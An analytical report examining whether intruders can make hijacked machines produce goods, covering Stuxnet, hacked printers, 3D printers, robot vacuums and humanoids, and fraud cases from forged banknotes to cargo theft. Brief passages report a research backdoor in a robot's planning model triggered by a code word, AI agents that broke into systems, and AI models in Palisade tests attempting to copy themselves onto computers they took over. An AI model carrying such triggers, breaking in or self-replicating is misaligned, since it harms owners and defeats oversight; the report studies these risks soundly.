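Inspectors kept a separate record that the plant's controllers could not alter. In February 2010 the IAEA reported that it had the feed, product, tails, cascades, and feed and withdrawal stations under surveillance, and that it had made 35 unannounced inspections since March 2007. It also analysed environmental samples from the site. Albright and Stricker (2011) thought inspectors would very probably detect a diversion by Iran itself within two months. An outsider with access only to the controllers would have had a much harder time hiding a diversion than Iran, which commanded the staff and owned the building.

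The inspectors saw an unusual number of broken centrifuges, but their checks did not reveal Stuxnet or explain the failures. But the checks were designed to detect missing uranium, and in a November 2010 report the IAEA (2010) concluded that, up to June, the plant had operated as Iran declared.

To remove the product, someone would have had to take a container from the withdrawal station and carry it past the guards. According to Warrick, cameras covered every entrance, and inspectors later examined each piece of equipment that had passed through. The product's weight would have been a lesser obstacle. Iran estimated that the plant made 48 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas in the last two weeks of October 2010, or about 3.4 kilograms a day.

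Natanz is an extreme case, because few factories have UN inspectors. A hijacked cement works would face much looser controls, but cement is worth so little per kilogram that the hijacker would need lorries instead of a container to carry off a valuable amount. Natanz is most useful as evidence about the limits of skill. Its attackers apparently understood the machinery better than almost any other known intruders, but they would still have needed people on site for the hardest parts of obtaining the product.

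### Have other attacks on control systems had a productive aim?

The known relatives and successors of Stuxnet took information or caused damage. Chien, OMurchu and Falliere report in *W32.Duqu* that Duqu, discovered in 2011, was nearly identical to Stuxnet but was designed for espionage. They attribute it to the people who wrote Stuxnet or to others with access to Stuxnet's source code. An intruder can in fact take data from a plant over a network.

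Zetter, in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, describes two incidents at Natanz after Stuxnet. A blast and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, and months later an explosion and blackout damaged centrifuges. Officials and news reports disagreed about the cause of the second explosion, so it may not have been an attack on control systems.

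The recent surveys by Ginter and colleagues, Claroty and Kaspersky also contain no clear case of a plant producing for an intruder. None of them covers every attack up to late 2026, so even together they can't show that nobody has tried.

Stuxnet's history is a reason for caution about gaps in the known cases. In 2007 someone submitted a sample of the early version to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files for malware, but the antivirus industry took six years to recognise what it was. Langner thinks analysts might never have found it without the later, more conspicuous version. A skilled intruder who made a plant produce a little extra without breaking anything could be even harder to find.

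## Hijacked printers, 3D printers and household robots

An intruder can change what an office printer produces just by sending it a new file, whereas commands alone could do little to change what the plant at Natanz made. 3D printers and household robots can also make or do new things on command, so they are the physical machines an intruder could most plausibly use.

### Leaflets on other people's paper

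In late November 2018, office printers in several countries printed an unsolicited page urging readers to subscribe to the YouTube channel of PewDiePie, a Swedish video game commentator who was competing with the Indian music label T-Series for the most subscribers. Someone using the name HackerGiraffe claimed responsibility and said the page had gone to 50,000 printers, according to Threatpost's *YouTuber PewDiePie Promoted Via 50K Hacked Printers*. TechRadar's *50,000 printers hacked to promote YouTuber* adds that HackerGiraffe had found 800,000 printers with open security settings and picked 50,000.

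No independent count of the affected printers seems to exist. In December HackerGiraffe claimed a second round, with 100,000 printers, and Hackread collected posts by recipients in Spain, Argentina, South Korea, Chile, the United Kingdom and the United States. The posts are good evidence that the pages came out on several continents, but they don't show whether a few hundred printers or 100,000 printed them, because most people who find a strange page in the printer probably don't post a photograph of it. HackerGiraffe's figures may also include printers that received the job but were out of paper.

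The owners had already loaded the paper and toner. If all 50,000 printers in the first round produced one sheet each, they used about 250 kilograms of paper, but no owner lost enough to care about. The leaflets also needed no transport, because HackerGiraffe wanted the people near the printers to read them. Posting 50,000 letters at 50 cents each would have cost $25,000. If HackerGiraffe had wanted leaflets to hand out at a concert, the printers would have been almost useless, because someone would have had to visit every office to collect the sheets.

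This was a productive hijacking of physical machines, but it couldn't have been covert, because people had to notice the leaflets for them to promote anything. The pages even told recipients to get their printers fixed.

Someone soon tried to make a business of hijacking printers. The Recycler's *YouTuber in viral printer hack* reports that Andrew Morris of the security company GreyNoise saw a person sending print jobs across the whole internet to advertise a worldwide printing service. It is unclear whether the service found any customers. It would have resembled email spam, except that every message uses up paper and gives the owner a reason to close the printer to outsiders.

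HackerGiraffe told reporters that a malicious hacker could have done far worse, such as stealing files, damaging the printers or using them to get into the office network. These crimes are mostly theft and sabotage, and none of them would have used the printers to make anything.

### Anycubic's uninvited file

A typical home 3D printer melts a plastic thread called filament and lays it down in thin layers to form an object. A digital file determines the shape, so the same machine can make a phone stand or a toy gear. It can't print steel objects or anything bigger than the space its nozzle can reach.

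On 27 February 2024, owners of some printers made by the Chinese company Anycubic found a new file on their machines' screens. The file's name identified it as a print job and the printer as hacked, but the file contained only a warning. Anycubic (2024) confirmed that an outsider had used a weakness in the cloud server through which owners operate their printers remotely.

Anycubic counted 237 affected devices and said its preliminary findings showed that more than 2,000 had received the file, but it didn't explain the difference between the two groups. According to the security company Bitdefender, the message's author claimed to have sent it to more than 2.9 million printers. Anycubic had a reason to keep the number low, and the author had a reason to exaggerate it. Their figures may also measure different things, since a message sent to a printer that is switched off may never arrive.

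The intruder apparently wanted to embarrass Anycubic into fixing its security. A forum user called "Dump" had complained that week of trying for two months to warn the company about two serious weaknesses. In its statement, Anycubic mentioned only an email that arrived the day before the files appeared. It did not report that any printer had made an object for the intruder. The company's later updates blocked a way of sending "abnormal commands" to the printers, so the intruder may have been able to start a print, but nobody appears to have shown that this was possible.

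### Bambu Lab's accidental production run

A fault at another manufacturer gives better evidence of what remote commands can do. On 15 August 2023, the cloud service of the 3D printer company Bambu Lab failed twice, for a total of 79 minutes. Some printers then started working although nobody had told them to.

Bambu Lab's *Initial Investigation in the Bambu Cloud Temporary Outage* (2023) suggested that printers had finished their jobs but the server had not received confirmation, so it sent the same jobs again. Three days later, Bambu Lab's *Update for Cloud Downtime* (2023) traced the fault to a lost connection that the software wrongly reported as restored. Instructions to start printing piled up in the meantime. When the connection really came back, the server sent them all, and any idle printer started printing.

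Some printers made a complete second copy of their last job, according to Fabbaloo's *Unintended Printathon* (2023), an article on a 3D printing news site. Others still had the first object on the plate and tried to print on top of it, which ruined the new object and in some cases drove the print head into the old one.

Bambu Lab was not hacked, but an intruder with the same control over its server could presumably have started jobs too. The accident shows that a remote command can produce a finished physical object with nobody in the room. However, most home 3D printers cannot remove a finished object, so each can print only one plateful before a person has to clear it.

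After the fault, Bambu Lab offered replacement parts and filament to owners who had suffered losses, and it made the check for a clear plate routine. Its more expensive printers would scan the plate before every job, and the cheaper ones would prompt the owner to confirm that it was empty. The check was designed to prevent accidents, but it also obstructs a hijacker. Owners can switch it off, and an intruder might manage to as well, but the previous print would still be in the way.

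### What a remote intruder could gain from a 3D printer

Suppose an intruder takes over 1,000 home 3D printers and has each make a part weighing 100 grams. Filament costs roughly $20 a kilogram, so the intruder has used about $2,000 of other people's plastic, but the parts are in 1,000 different homes. Even if every owner agreed to mail theirs for $5, the postage would come to $5,000. The intruder could have bought the filament and printed the parts at home for much less.

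TeamTNT's tiny cryptocurrency earnings from each server accumulated in a few wallets with no extra work. But somebody has to collect plastic parts printed in different houses, so hijacking more printers brings more collection work along with more goods.

The owner would probably notice, too. A 100-gram part can take hours to print, the machine makes noise as it moves, and the finished job leaves an unfamiliar object on the plate and less plastic on the spool.

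An intruder is more likely to get something useful from a hijacked printer if he can walk up to it. A student can queue a job on a university machine overnight and collect the part in the morning, but he hardly needs to be a hacker to do this, and most people would call it misuse of the printer. A print shop that posts its parts could send them to a distant intruder, but then it is simplest for him to put a false order into the shop's records without hijacking the printers.

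Delivery is also an obstacle to hijacking DNA synthesis companies, which make strands of DNA to order. Researchers showed in 2020 that malware could alter a customer's order, but the product would still go to the customer.

### Robot vacuums under a stranger's control

Unlike printers, robots can move things, including themselves. The most common household robots are vacuum cleaners, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to control other people's vacuums.

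In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a video game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch their live cameras, switch on their microphones and see roughly where they were, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He also said he could put together floor plans of the homes.

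Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, took the same number from Popular Science, so it isn't an independent count. A post on X put the total at over 10,000 and said the flaw also allowed control of the robots' movements. Popular Science doesn't describe Azdoufal driving a stranger's vacuum, and he chose not to exploit his access. He took his findings to The Verge, a technology news site, which contacted DJI. DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with two updates on 8 and 10 February.

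A similar flaw in Shark vacuums may have exposed many more machines. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted a digital certificate, a kind of electronic identity card, from one vacuum and found that Shark's cloud service would accept it as permission to command others. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* notes that extracting the certificate required physical access to a vacuum, though the later steps could be done from anywhere.

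In 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark devices in one region of the service, and about 674,000 gave a reply associated with the command feature. But the only vacuum known to have carried out his commands was a second one he had bought for the test, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The manufacturer learned of the flaw in March 2026 and fixed it by 20 July. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

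An intruder who gained control of 674,000 vacuums could do little physical work with them beyond cleaning floors, because most have no arm and can't pick anything up. Their cameras and microphones would be more useful, since the intruder could receive video and sound over the network. Driving a vacuum into a particular room to film it would use its wheels as well as its computer, so it would count as hijacking a physical machine, although it would still produce only data.

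### Humanoids and robot dogs

A humanoid robot has arms as well as cameras, so an intruder who took one over could do more physically. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a way to take complete control of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 and H1 humanoids and two models of robot dog. An attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, usually a few dozen metres at most. As proof, they published a way to restart a robot. They also warned that one infected robot could infect others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

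Unitree stopped answering the two researchers in July 2025, and in late September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes. In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new way to take over a version of the G1 from Bluetooth range. The attack gave him control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. Like Makris and Finisterre, he believes it could spread from robot to robot, but he tested this on only two robots in one room.

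When Laflamme published his findings, nobody had publicly confirmed a fixed version of the robot's software, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*. Unitree released an update a few days later that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked the fix himself, according to Modern Robotics.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1 and described two ways an intruder could use it. One is surveillance, since the robot was already sending sensor readings and status information to outside servers every five minutes without its operator noticing. The other is as a base for attacking other computers, since an AI agent running on the robot could prepare the attack. Neither use requires the robot to move, which is telling because Mayoral-Vilches runs a robot security company and had every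 reason to describe dramatic uses.

The Vision 60, a rugged robot dog used by armed forces and security teams, had an even simpler weakness. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could steer it and watch through its cameras without logging in. Spain's national cybersecurity agency reported no fix for this or for two related flaws.

These cases don't seem unusual. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, published a database of known weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Of the 255 entries specific to robots, 167 were flaws an attacker could use over a network without logging in or waiting for the owner to do anything. Only 127 had a confirmed fix. The database lists weaknesses rather than attacks, and its figures may not represent all robots in use because researchers mostly study robots they can afford to buy.

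### Fetching and carrying

Hijacking a 3D printer is so unrewarding because someone still has to be there to unload it, reload it and collect what it makes. A robot could in principle lift the finished part off the plate, put in a new spool and take the part to the front door, where an accomplice or a courier might collect it. An intruder could also use a hijacked robot for ordinary theft, for example by having it carry the owner's laptop out to the street.

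A laboratory test shows that tampering can redirect a robot that handles objects. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that computer scientists hid a backdoor, a secret way of triggering different behaviour, in the AI model that planned a mobile robot's actions. The robot fetched objects and then went for a model hand. A single code word was enough to trigger the harmful behaviour. The scientists tested whether the robot would do harm, which requires much less of a robot than a useful errand does. An attack can frighten people even if the robot drops the knife halfway, whereas a delivery fails if it drops the parcel.

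Battery life and strength limit the errands a robot could run. Unitree advertises about two hours of battery life and an arm load of two to three kilograms for the G1. At three kilometres an hour, it could walk three kilometres and back on one charge if it met no stairs or locked doors. It could carry a spool of filament or a finished plastic part, but not a box of five reams of office paper, which weighs about 12 kilograms.

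Dexterity is probably a tighter limit at present. 1X sells a humanoid for the home and claims that it can clean dishes and crack walnuts, but Popular Science notes that it often needs human help. A hijacker who controlled the robot's movement computer would still need a program for opening an unfamiliar front door. Similarly, some AI models in Palisade's tests often took over a computer but failed to get a working copy running there.

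An intruder could make up for a robot's lack of skill by steering it himself or having an AI system steer it. A person who steers has to give each robot full attention until the task is done, so he can't control many at once, whereas a botnet operator can command two million television boxes simultaneously. Hijacked robots in different homes also can't combine their strength to lift a heavy box, though a few in the same warehouse might.

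People in the house could see a hijacked humanoid leaving with a parcel, whereas they couldn't see a relay program running on their television box. The intruder could use the robot's own cameras and microphones to tell when everyone was out or asleep, and send it then. Neighbours might still see it in the street, and doorbell cameras might record it. Robot vacuums attract less suspicion because owners expect them to set off on their own. If people come to expect the same of humanoids, it will be harder to tell an errand ordered by an intruder from one ordered by the owner.

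## Physical goods obtained by forged orders, front companies and cargo fraud

Until robots can load machines and carry parcels reliably, anyone who wants goods from someone else's factory needs people to do that work. Swindlers and smugglers have tricked people into doing it or paid them. They obtained real banknotes from the Bank of Portugal's printer, and thousands of centrifuge parts from a Malaysian engineering firm. Criminals also hack computers to steal finished goods from ports and lorries, but they still need drivers to collect the goods.

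### A forged order for real banknotes

In 1925 the London firm Waterlow and Sons printed 580,000 Portuguese banknotes for a group of swindlers, believing that the Bank of Portugal had ordered them. Waterlow had printed genuine notes for the Bank under contracts from 1922 and 1924, and it used the Bank's plates for the swindlers' notes. Each note was for 500 escudos, then worth about £5, so the print run had a face value of about £2.9 million.

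*The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (Wigan, 2004) traces the plan to a prison in Oporto, where Artur Alves Reis was serving a sentence for arms dealing and embezzlement in 1924. Reis read a speech in which a former prime minister revealed that the Bank sometimes had notes printed without recording them in its books or telling the government. This made a secret order more plausible. Reis also noticed that no department at the Bank was responsible for catching duplicate note numbers. Since 1891 the Bank had not had to exchange its notes for gold or silver, so anyone who could order notes in its name would have to pay only for the printing.

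After his release, Reis posed as the Bank's agent for a secret loan to Angola, then a Portuguese colony. He forged the contracts on official stamped paper. In December 1924 a Dutch associate, Karel Marang, took the proposal to Waterlow. According to the cover story, the Bank's directors were divided over the loan, so Waterlow had to keep it secret and deal with the Bank only through Reis's group.

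Waterlow's chairman, Sir William Waterlow, tried to check the order by asking for the written consent of the Bank's governor, but he gave the request to Marang, who passed it to Reis. Reis forged a reply that thanked the firm for "your attention and special care in consulting me". Papers Past's *Ex-Lord Mayor of London Sued by Bank of Portugal*, a newspaper account of the later lawsuit, reports that all but one of the letters to the Bank went through Marang, and that Waterlow's agent in Lisbon warned the London office that the Bank had not authorised any notes for a colony. A visit to the Bank would probably have ended the scheme before Waterlow printed any notes.

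Marang took the notes to Reis under diplomatic cover, using a Liberian consul's privileges and a pass from Portugal's minister in the Netherlands. In June 1925 a bribed Venezuelan diplomat brought in another 150,000. In Oporto, Reis hired freelance currency dealers to exchange the notes for foreign money on the black market. His helpers also paid notes into suburban bank branches and withdrew genuine ones from the same banks' head offices. He then founded his own bank and used it to buy shares in the Bank of Portugal, the only institution that could start proceedings against forgers of its notes. He needed 45,000 voting shares to control it, and by early November he had 10,000.

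The quality of the notes protected Reis for months. When a suspicious bank manager sent one to the Bank of Portugal, the Bank replied that it was genuine. But Reis's own bank was making enormous loans without needing deposits, and in late November the Lisbon newspaper *O Século* began asking where the bank's money came from. A counterfeiting expert then examined the notes and found duplicate serial numbers, and the newspaper revealed the swindle on 5 December.

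The Bank could hardly tell the two kinds of note apart, so it withdrew the whole design and honoured every note handed in by 26 December. These included 207,706 of the swindlers' notes, according to *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*, a summary on the legal database Casemine. Reis's group had therefore put just over a third of the print run into circulation in about ten months.

Historians give different figures for the scale of the fraud because they count different notes. Bull (1997), in *Alves Reis and the Portuguese Bank Note Scandal of 1925*, puts the illicit notes at about 16.5% of all banknotes circulating in Portugal, which is consistent with counting the full print run. Wigan counts only the notes Reis spent and calculates they increased the country's cash and bank reserves by 5.9%.

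Reis received 20 years in prison, and a Dutch court gave Marang eleven months. The Bank sued Waterlow in 1928. Waterlow argued that the Bank had lost only the cost of printing replacement notes, because it did not have to redeem them in gold. Two of the five judges in the House of Lords agreed and would have awarded £8,922 for printing. The other three held that the Bank had lost the face value of each replacement note, because it had given away real purchasing power. They put the loss at £1,098,822, subtracted £488,430 that the Bank had recovered from the conspirators' assets, and ordered Waterlow to pay the remaining £610,392.

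Reis forged the Bank's consent, but Waterlow agreed to run its presses, so he did not hijack them in the sense used here. Banknotes were an unusually convenient product to order by fraud. The notes that the Bank exchanged were worth more than a hundred times the printing costs mentioned in the case, they were easy to carry, and any shop in Portugal would take them. Someone who ordered bricks the same way would need lorries to move them and would have to find a buyer.

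### Centrifuge parts for Libya

A customer can also place a real order, pay for it and lie only about what the goods are for. The network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan obtained parts for Libya's uranium centrifuges this way. Stuxnet later damaged the same kind of centrifuge at Natanz.

The producer was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a firm with about 30 permanent staff in the Malaysian town of Shah Alam. It cut and shaped metal parts, including car parts, for other companies. Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) gives the results of an official investigation. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai and a close associate of Khan, placed a single order worth about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.4 million at the time. SCOPE made 14 types of component and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between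 December 2002 and August 2003.

Khan's network also helped equip the factory it used. SCOPE's production site dated only from 2001, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that it existed specifically to make these components for another Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries. Tahir recommended a technical consultant, Urs Tinner, who worked at SCOPE full time from April 2002. Tinner imported and installed machine tools and recommended buying the aluminium. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of it from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The police said that neither the metal nor its purchase broke any export rule.

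The staff believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Tinner took back each drawing when a component was finished and erased the technical drawings on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

SCOPE said in its defence that it had made what the drawings showed. A company representative told Dawn that he couldn't tell what a part was for by looking at it. The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know they were making centrifuge parts or that Tahir would send them to Libya. The delivery papers at the factory mentioned only Dubai.

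That conclusion warrants some caution. The prime minister's son controlled SCOPE's parent company, according to The Star's *Probe firm without fear or favour, PM tells police* (2004). The prime minister told the police to investigate impartially, but two weeks before they published their report, he was already welcoming a finding that no Malaysian company could build a centrifuge. The report also argues at length that Malaysia had broken no rules, and it gives the number of component types as 14 in one place and 12 in another.

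Still, the claim of ignorance is plausible for most of the staff. The parts resembled ones used in oil drilling and water treatment. Malaysia's nuclear experts saw photographs of the parts and could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge. SCOPE did not make the rotating parts, which would have been much more revealing. The police believed that some of the other suppliers in Khan's network also did not know what their equipment was for.

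American and British intelligence services told Malaysia about the order. On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, in the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers bound for Libya. The containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The police list nine types of part, about 25,000 pieces in all, including 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings. The matching numbers suggest that the buyers planned to assemble about 2,200 centrifuges.

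Tahir claimed that a Turkish supplier's goods on the same ship reached Libya despite the seizure, and that he sent electrical equipment there through Dubai two weeks later. The network had also been equipping a workshop in Libya to make centrifuge parts that it could not obtain elsewhere. It sent machines from Spain and Italy and arranged training courses in Spain for seven or eight Libyan technicians.

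### The night shift that nobody ordered

A worker with a key can run a factory's machines without any order. In the electronics trade, a "ghost shift" is an extra production run made off the books, typically late at night and often with material the factory had meant to scrap. If the owner has not consented, this is a covert productive hijacking of a physical plant, though done by hand rather than over a network.

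bunniestudios' *On MicroSD Problems* (2010), a blog post by the hardware engineer Andrew Huang, describes a suspected case. In December 2009 Huang's company, Chumby, was having a small electronic device made in China when an unusual number of units began to fail. All the faulty units contained Kingston memory cards from a single batch. Once the factory had removed that batch, about a thousand cards in total, the failure rate returned to normal.

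One suspect card had a blank date of manufacture and the serial number 2,400, while a normal card from the same distributor had a number above 2.6 billion. Every card in the suspect batch carried the same lot code, whereas the code on normal cards changed with each tray of 96. Huang then bought about ten more cards in Shenzhen's markets and dissolved several cards' casings in acid. The suspect card had the same controller chip as a card he had seen a family putting into Kingston packaging at a market stall.

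Huang considers very low serial numbers typical of a ghost shift, in which a worker runs the line without permission. The worker may not know how to set the numbers, or may not care. The cards can still look authentic because they are made on the same equipment as the real ones.

But the evidence falls well short of proof. Huang had bought the cards from an authorised distributor, and Kingston insisted that they were genuine, though it exchanged them without explaining the numbers. Huang hesitated to call them fakes and did not identify a worker or a factory. A careless subcontractor working normal hours with Kingston's approval might have left the same traces. The Los Angeles Times article *Bad memory card?* (2010) repeats the ghost-shift explanation, but it relies on Huang's findings, so it is not independent support.

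If Huang was right, the worker had almost everything that an outside hacker would lack. The machines were already set up for the product, scrap material was nearby, and the worker could load it and carry the output away. The output was also easy to hide, because a thousand of these cards, worth $4,000 to $5,000, take up less space than the inside of a coffee mug. According to the Los Angeles Times, such goods go to distributors or to the thousands of market stalls that sell electronics. A worker at a bottling plant could also run an extra shift, but would have much more trouble smuggling the bottles out.

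### Containers taken from the port of Antwerp

Hacking plays a larger part when the goods already exist. From June 2011, a drug gang based in the Netherlands used hackers to help it collect containers from the Belgian port of Antwerp. The BBC's *Police warning after drug traffickers' cyber-attack* reports that the gang hid cocaine and heroin among legal cargoes such as timber and bananas from South America. The hackers broke into the networks of at least two companies at the port and obtained the containers' locations and security details. The gang could then send lorry drivers to take a container before its rightful owner arrived.

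This is diversion, since the hackers only obtained the information a driver needed to pose as the right driver. ASIS International's *Hackers Turn to Cargo Crime* (2014) adds that the hackers changed records to make the containers' contents seem harmless, a detail missing from the BBC's account.

Even the hacking required someone to go to the port. After the companies discovered the first intrusion and installed a firewall, the hackers got into the buildings and attached devices to computers to record what staff typed.

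The scheme came to light because whole containers kept disappearing. In 2013 Belgian and Dutch police searched more than 20 homes and businesses and found over a tonne of cocaine with a street value of £130 million, a similar amount of heroin, and €1.3 million in a suitcase. That January, gunmen had fired assault rifles at a lorry driver who had no connection to the gang. The driver had unknowingly taken a container that allegedly held cocaine before the gang's own driver could collect it, despite the gang's access to the port's computers.

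A court later convicted three Flemish IT specialists and sentenced one of them to eight years, according to the IT magazine Computable. The magazine, citing a newspaper's reading of the judgment, reports that the hackers got into the systems of almost all the large shipping lines and container terminals at the port in 2012 and 2013. The BBC's report, which appeared before the trial, described intrusions at only two companies.

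Criminals kept using the method. A shipping company gives each container a PIN code once somebody has paid for its transport, and a driver must present the code and other documents at the dock. In 2018 the port of Rotterdam noticed a sharp rise in missing and misdirected containers, and the authorities found that traffickers were getting the codes through hackers or corrupt employees. OCCRP's *Inside Job*, an investigation by a network of journalists, cites experts who think traffickers with such data need little more than one corrupt employee and a lorry driver.

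In a more recent case, an appeals court in Amsterdam sentenced a man to seven years in prison for hacking a port company in 2020 and 2021. He had persuaded an employee at an Antwerp terminal to plug a memory stick carrying malware into a work computer. Prosecutors said the operation brought in 210 kilograms of cocaine through Rotterdam, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

### Lorryloads stolen through hacked accounts

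North American criminals now use hacked accounts to steal ordinary goods. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes how they exploit load boards, the websites where brokers advertise shipments and haulage companies bid to carry them. The criminals take over a real haulier's accounts, accept a shipment in its name and hire another driver, who may not know about the theft, to collect it. The paperwork gives a false destination, where complicit drivers take the cargo, and the criminals then sell it.

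The haulier whose name the criminals used may learn of the fraud only when brokers call about missing loads. Sometimes the criminals also demand a ransom to reveal where the cargo is.

Proofpoint, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, is highly confident that the hackers it has followed work with organised crime groups. Its *Remote access, real cargo* counts nearly two dozen of the hackers' email campaigns in about two months of 2025, some with fewer than ten messages and others with more than a thousand. The stolen goods range from electronics to energy drinks, and Proofpoint expects them to be sold online or shipped overseas.

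The FBI puts cargo theft losses in the United States and Canada at nearly $725 million in 2025, up 60% from 2024. The number of confirmed thefts rose by 18% and their average value by 36%, to $273,990, so most of the increase came from thieves choosing more valuable loads. These figures appear to cover all cargo theft, and the FBI does not give the share that involved hacking.

Other estimates are far higher. ThaiCERT's *Cyberattacks Fuel Cargo Theft in the Logistics Industry, Causing Billions in Losses* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, puts North American losses in 2025 at $6.6 billion. Proofpoint cites an insurance industry body's estimate of $34 billion a year, about 47 times the FBI's figure. The estimates may cover different places and kinds of loss, and many companies probably don't report thefts. The FBI's figure is the safest minimum because the bureau links it to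 a count of confirmed incidents.

The average load was worth as much as TeamTNT would have mined on about 340,000 hijacked systems at 81 cents each. Thieves earn less than that because they have to sell stolen goods at a discount, but one success can still justify weeks of work by several people. The online part of the fraud is easy to repeat, and criminals sometimes post tens of thousands of fake loads, but the physical part is harder to repeat because every stolen load needs its own lorry, driver and buyer.

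### Who cooperated, who paid and who collected

| Case | Why people made or released the goods | Who took delivery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterlow, 1925 | The printer believed a forged order | Marang, with diplomatic cover | Press questions and duplicate note numbers |
| SCOPE, 2002–2003 | The managers believed the parts were for oil and gas, according to the police | A trading company in Dubai | Foreign intelligence and a ship search |
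| Memory cards, 2009 (if a ghost shift) | A worker ran the machines in secret | Dealers or a distributor | A customer's faulty devices |
| Antwerp, 2011–2013 | Drivers arrived with the right details | The gang's lorry drivers | Missing containers |
| Cargo fraud, 2025 | Brokers believed they had hired a real haulier | Drivers who were deceived or in on the plan | Missing loads |

In the first three cases, the goods were newly made, probably by the machines' usual operators. Waterlow's printers and SCOPE's machinists thought they were filling ordinary orders, while the supposed ghost-shift worker would have known the work was illicit. None of these schemes required hacking a production machine. Hackers were important in Antwerp and in the cargo frauds, where the goods already existed and the gangs needed information or a false identity to collect them.

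Each scheme also cost somebody money. Reis's group had to pay for the notes it ordered, and Tahir's order was worth millions of dollars to SCOPE. The Antwerp traffickers hired hackers as well as drivers. Even when a ghost shift uses scrap material, a factory has paid for it. The miners and botnet operators had expenses too, but once they had taken over a machine, it kept working for them without their having to place more orders or hire drivers.

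Helpers create risks as well as costs. Reis depended on Marang, several diplomats and a group of currency dealers, any of whom could have betrayed him or made a mistake. SCOPE's staff could later describe Tinner's unusual habits to the police. A 3D printer started remotely couldn't give such a description, but it couldn't arrange a lorry either. An emailed order might look the same whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and the factory would still require payment and an address.

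In all five cases, the deception was discovered after the goods had been made, usually because someone further along the supply chain noticed something odd. That pattern may partly reflect which cases became public. If a factory fills a false order and nobody questions it, the factory will have recorded an ordinary sale.

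## Why hijacked computers produce for intruders and factories rarely do

The cases differ in many ways besides the type of machine. The table compares them on the six questions about access, new instructions, inputs, output, detection and copying.

| Case | Getting in | Can instructions alone change the product? | Inputs | How the output travels | Who notices | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
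| Television boxes (Aisuru, Kimwolf) | Easy | Yes | Household's power and broadband | Network | Internet providers and researchers, seldom owners | Millions |
| Cloud servers mining coins (TeamTNT) | Easy if badly protected | Yes | Customer's server time | Network | Whoever checks the bill | Allegedly over 10,000 |
| Resold AI access (Bizarre Bazaar) | Often no password | Yes | Owner's server or account | Network | Whoever checks bills or logs | Thousands within reach |
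| AI agents (ROME, OpenAI) | ROME was already inside; OpenAI's agents broke in | Yes | Mostly the developer's computing | Network | Firewalls and security staff | Little evidence |
| Decoy factory's computers | Easy | Yes | The firm's power and network | Network | The researchers | Easy |
| Decoy factory's production line | Partly open | Nobody tried | No real materials | No real goods | The researchers | Nobody tried |
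| Natanz centrifuges | Very hard | Only within fixed pipework | Iran's uranium | Someone would have to carry it out | Staff and inspectors | One plant |
| Office printers | Easy | Yes, any page | Office's paper and toner | Stays with its readers | Recipients, as intended | 50,000 claimed |
| Home 3D printers | Through the maker's server | Yes, small plastic objects | Owner's filament | Stays on the plate | Owner | Thousands, one plateful each |
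| Household robots | Through a server or Bluetooth | Yes, within the robot's skill | Owner's electricity | Video by network, objects on foot | People nearby | Thousands of vacuums |
| Deceptive orders (Waterlow, SCOPE) | By deceiving managers | No, staff set up the machines | Factory buys, customer pays | Courier or ship | Press or foreign intelligence | One order at a time |
| Suspected ghost shift | Worker with access | No need, the line was ready | Factory's scrap | By hand | A customer | One line |
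| Diverted cargo (Antwerp, load boards) | Hacking, bribery or deceit | No need, the goods existed | Shipper's goods | Lorry | Owners of missing goods | One lorry per load |

In every case in the table where an intruder kept gaining something without sending anyone to collect it, the product travelled over a network. The table lists well-documented cases rather than a random sample, so it can't measure how much each factor matters, and the way the machines work is better evidence.

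Difficulty of access explains little of the difference. In *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, a title that refers to a large botnet of routers and cameras, Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) counted about 100,000 industrial control devices directly connected to the internet. Many obeyed commands without checking who had sent them. Of more than 10,000 devices followed for four years, over 60% kept the same internet address for years, and fewer than a quarter ever received a software update. Yet the researchers found little criminal interest in industrial equipment, and little skill with it, in data from 120 decoys around the world and 70 million posts on hacker forums.

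### Machines built for a single motion

Factories use specialised machines because these make each product far more cheaply. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, gives an example in *Toward deep automation*. Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions to make. One factory has 1,000 general-purpose robots, each making a whole product by itself. Another has a chain of 1,000 simple devices, each of which makes one motion and passes the product along. If the robots and devices work at the same speed, each factory averages one product in the time one motion takes. But if a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as many products for the same money.

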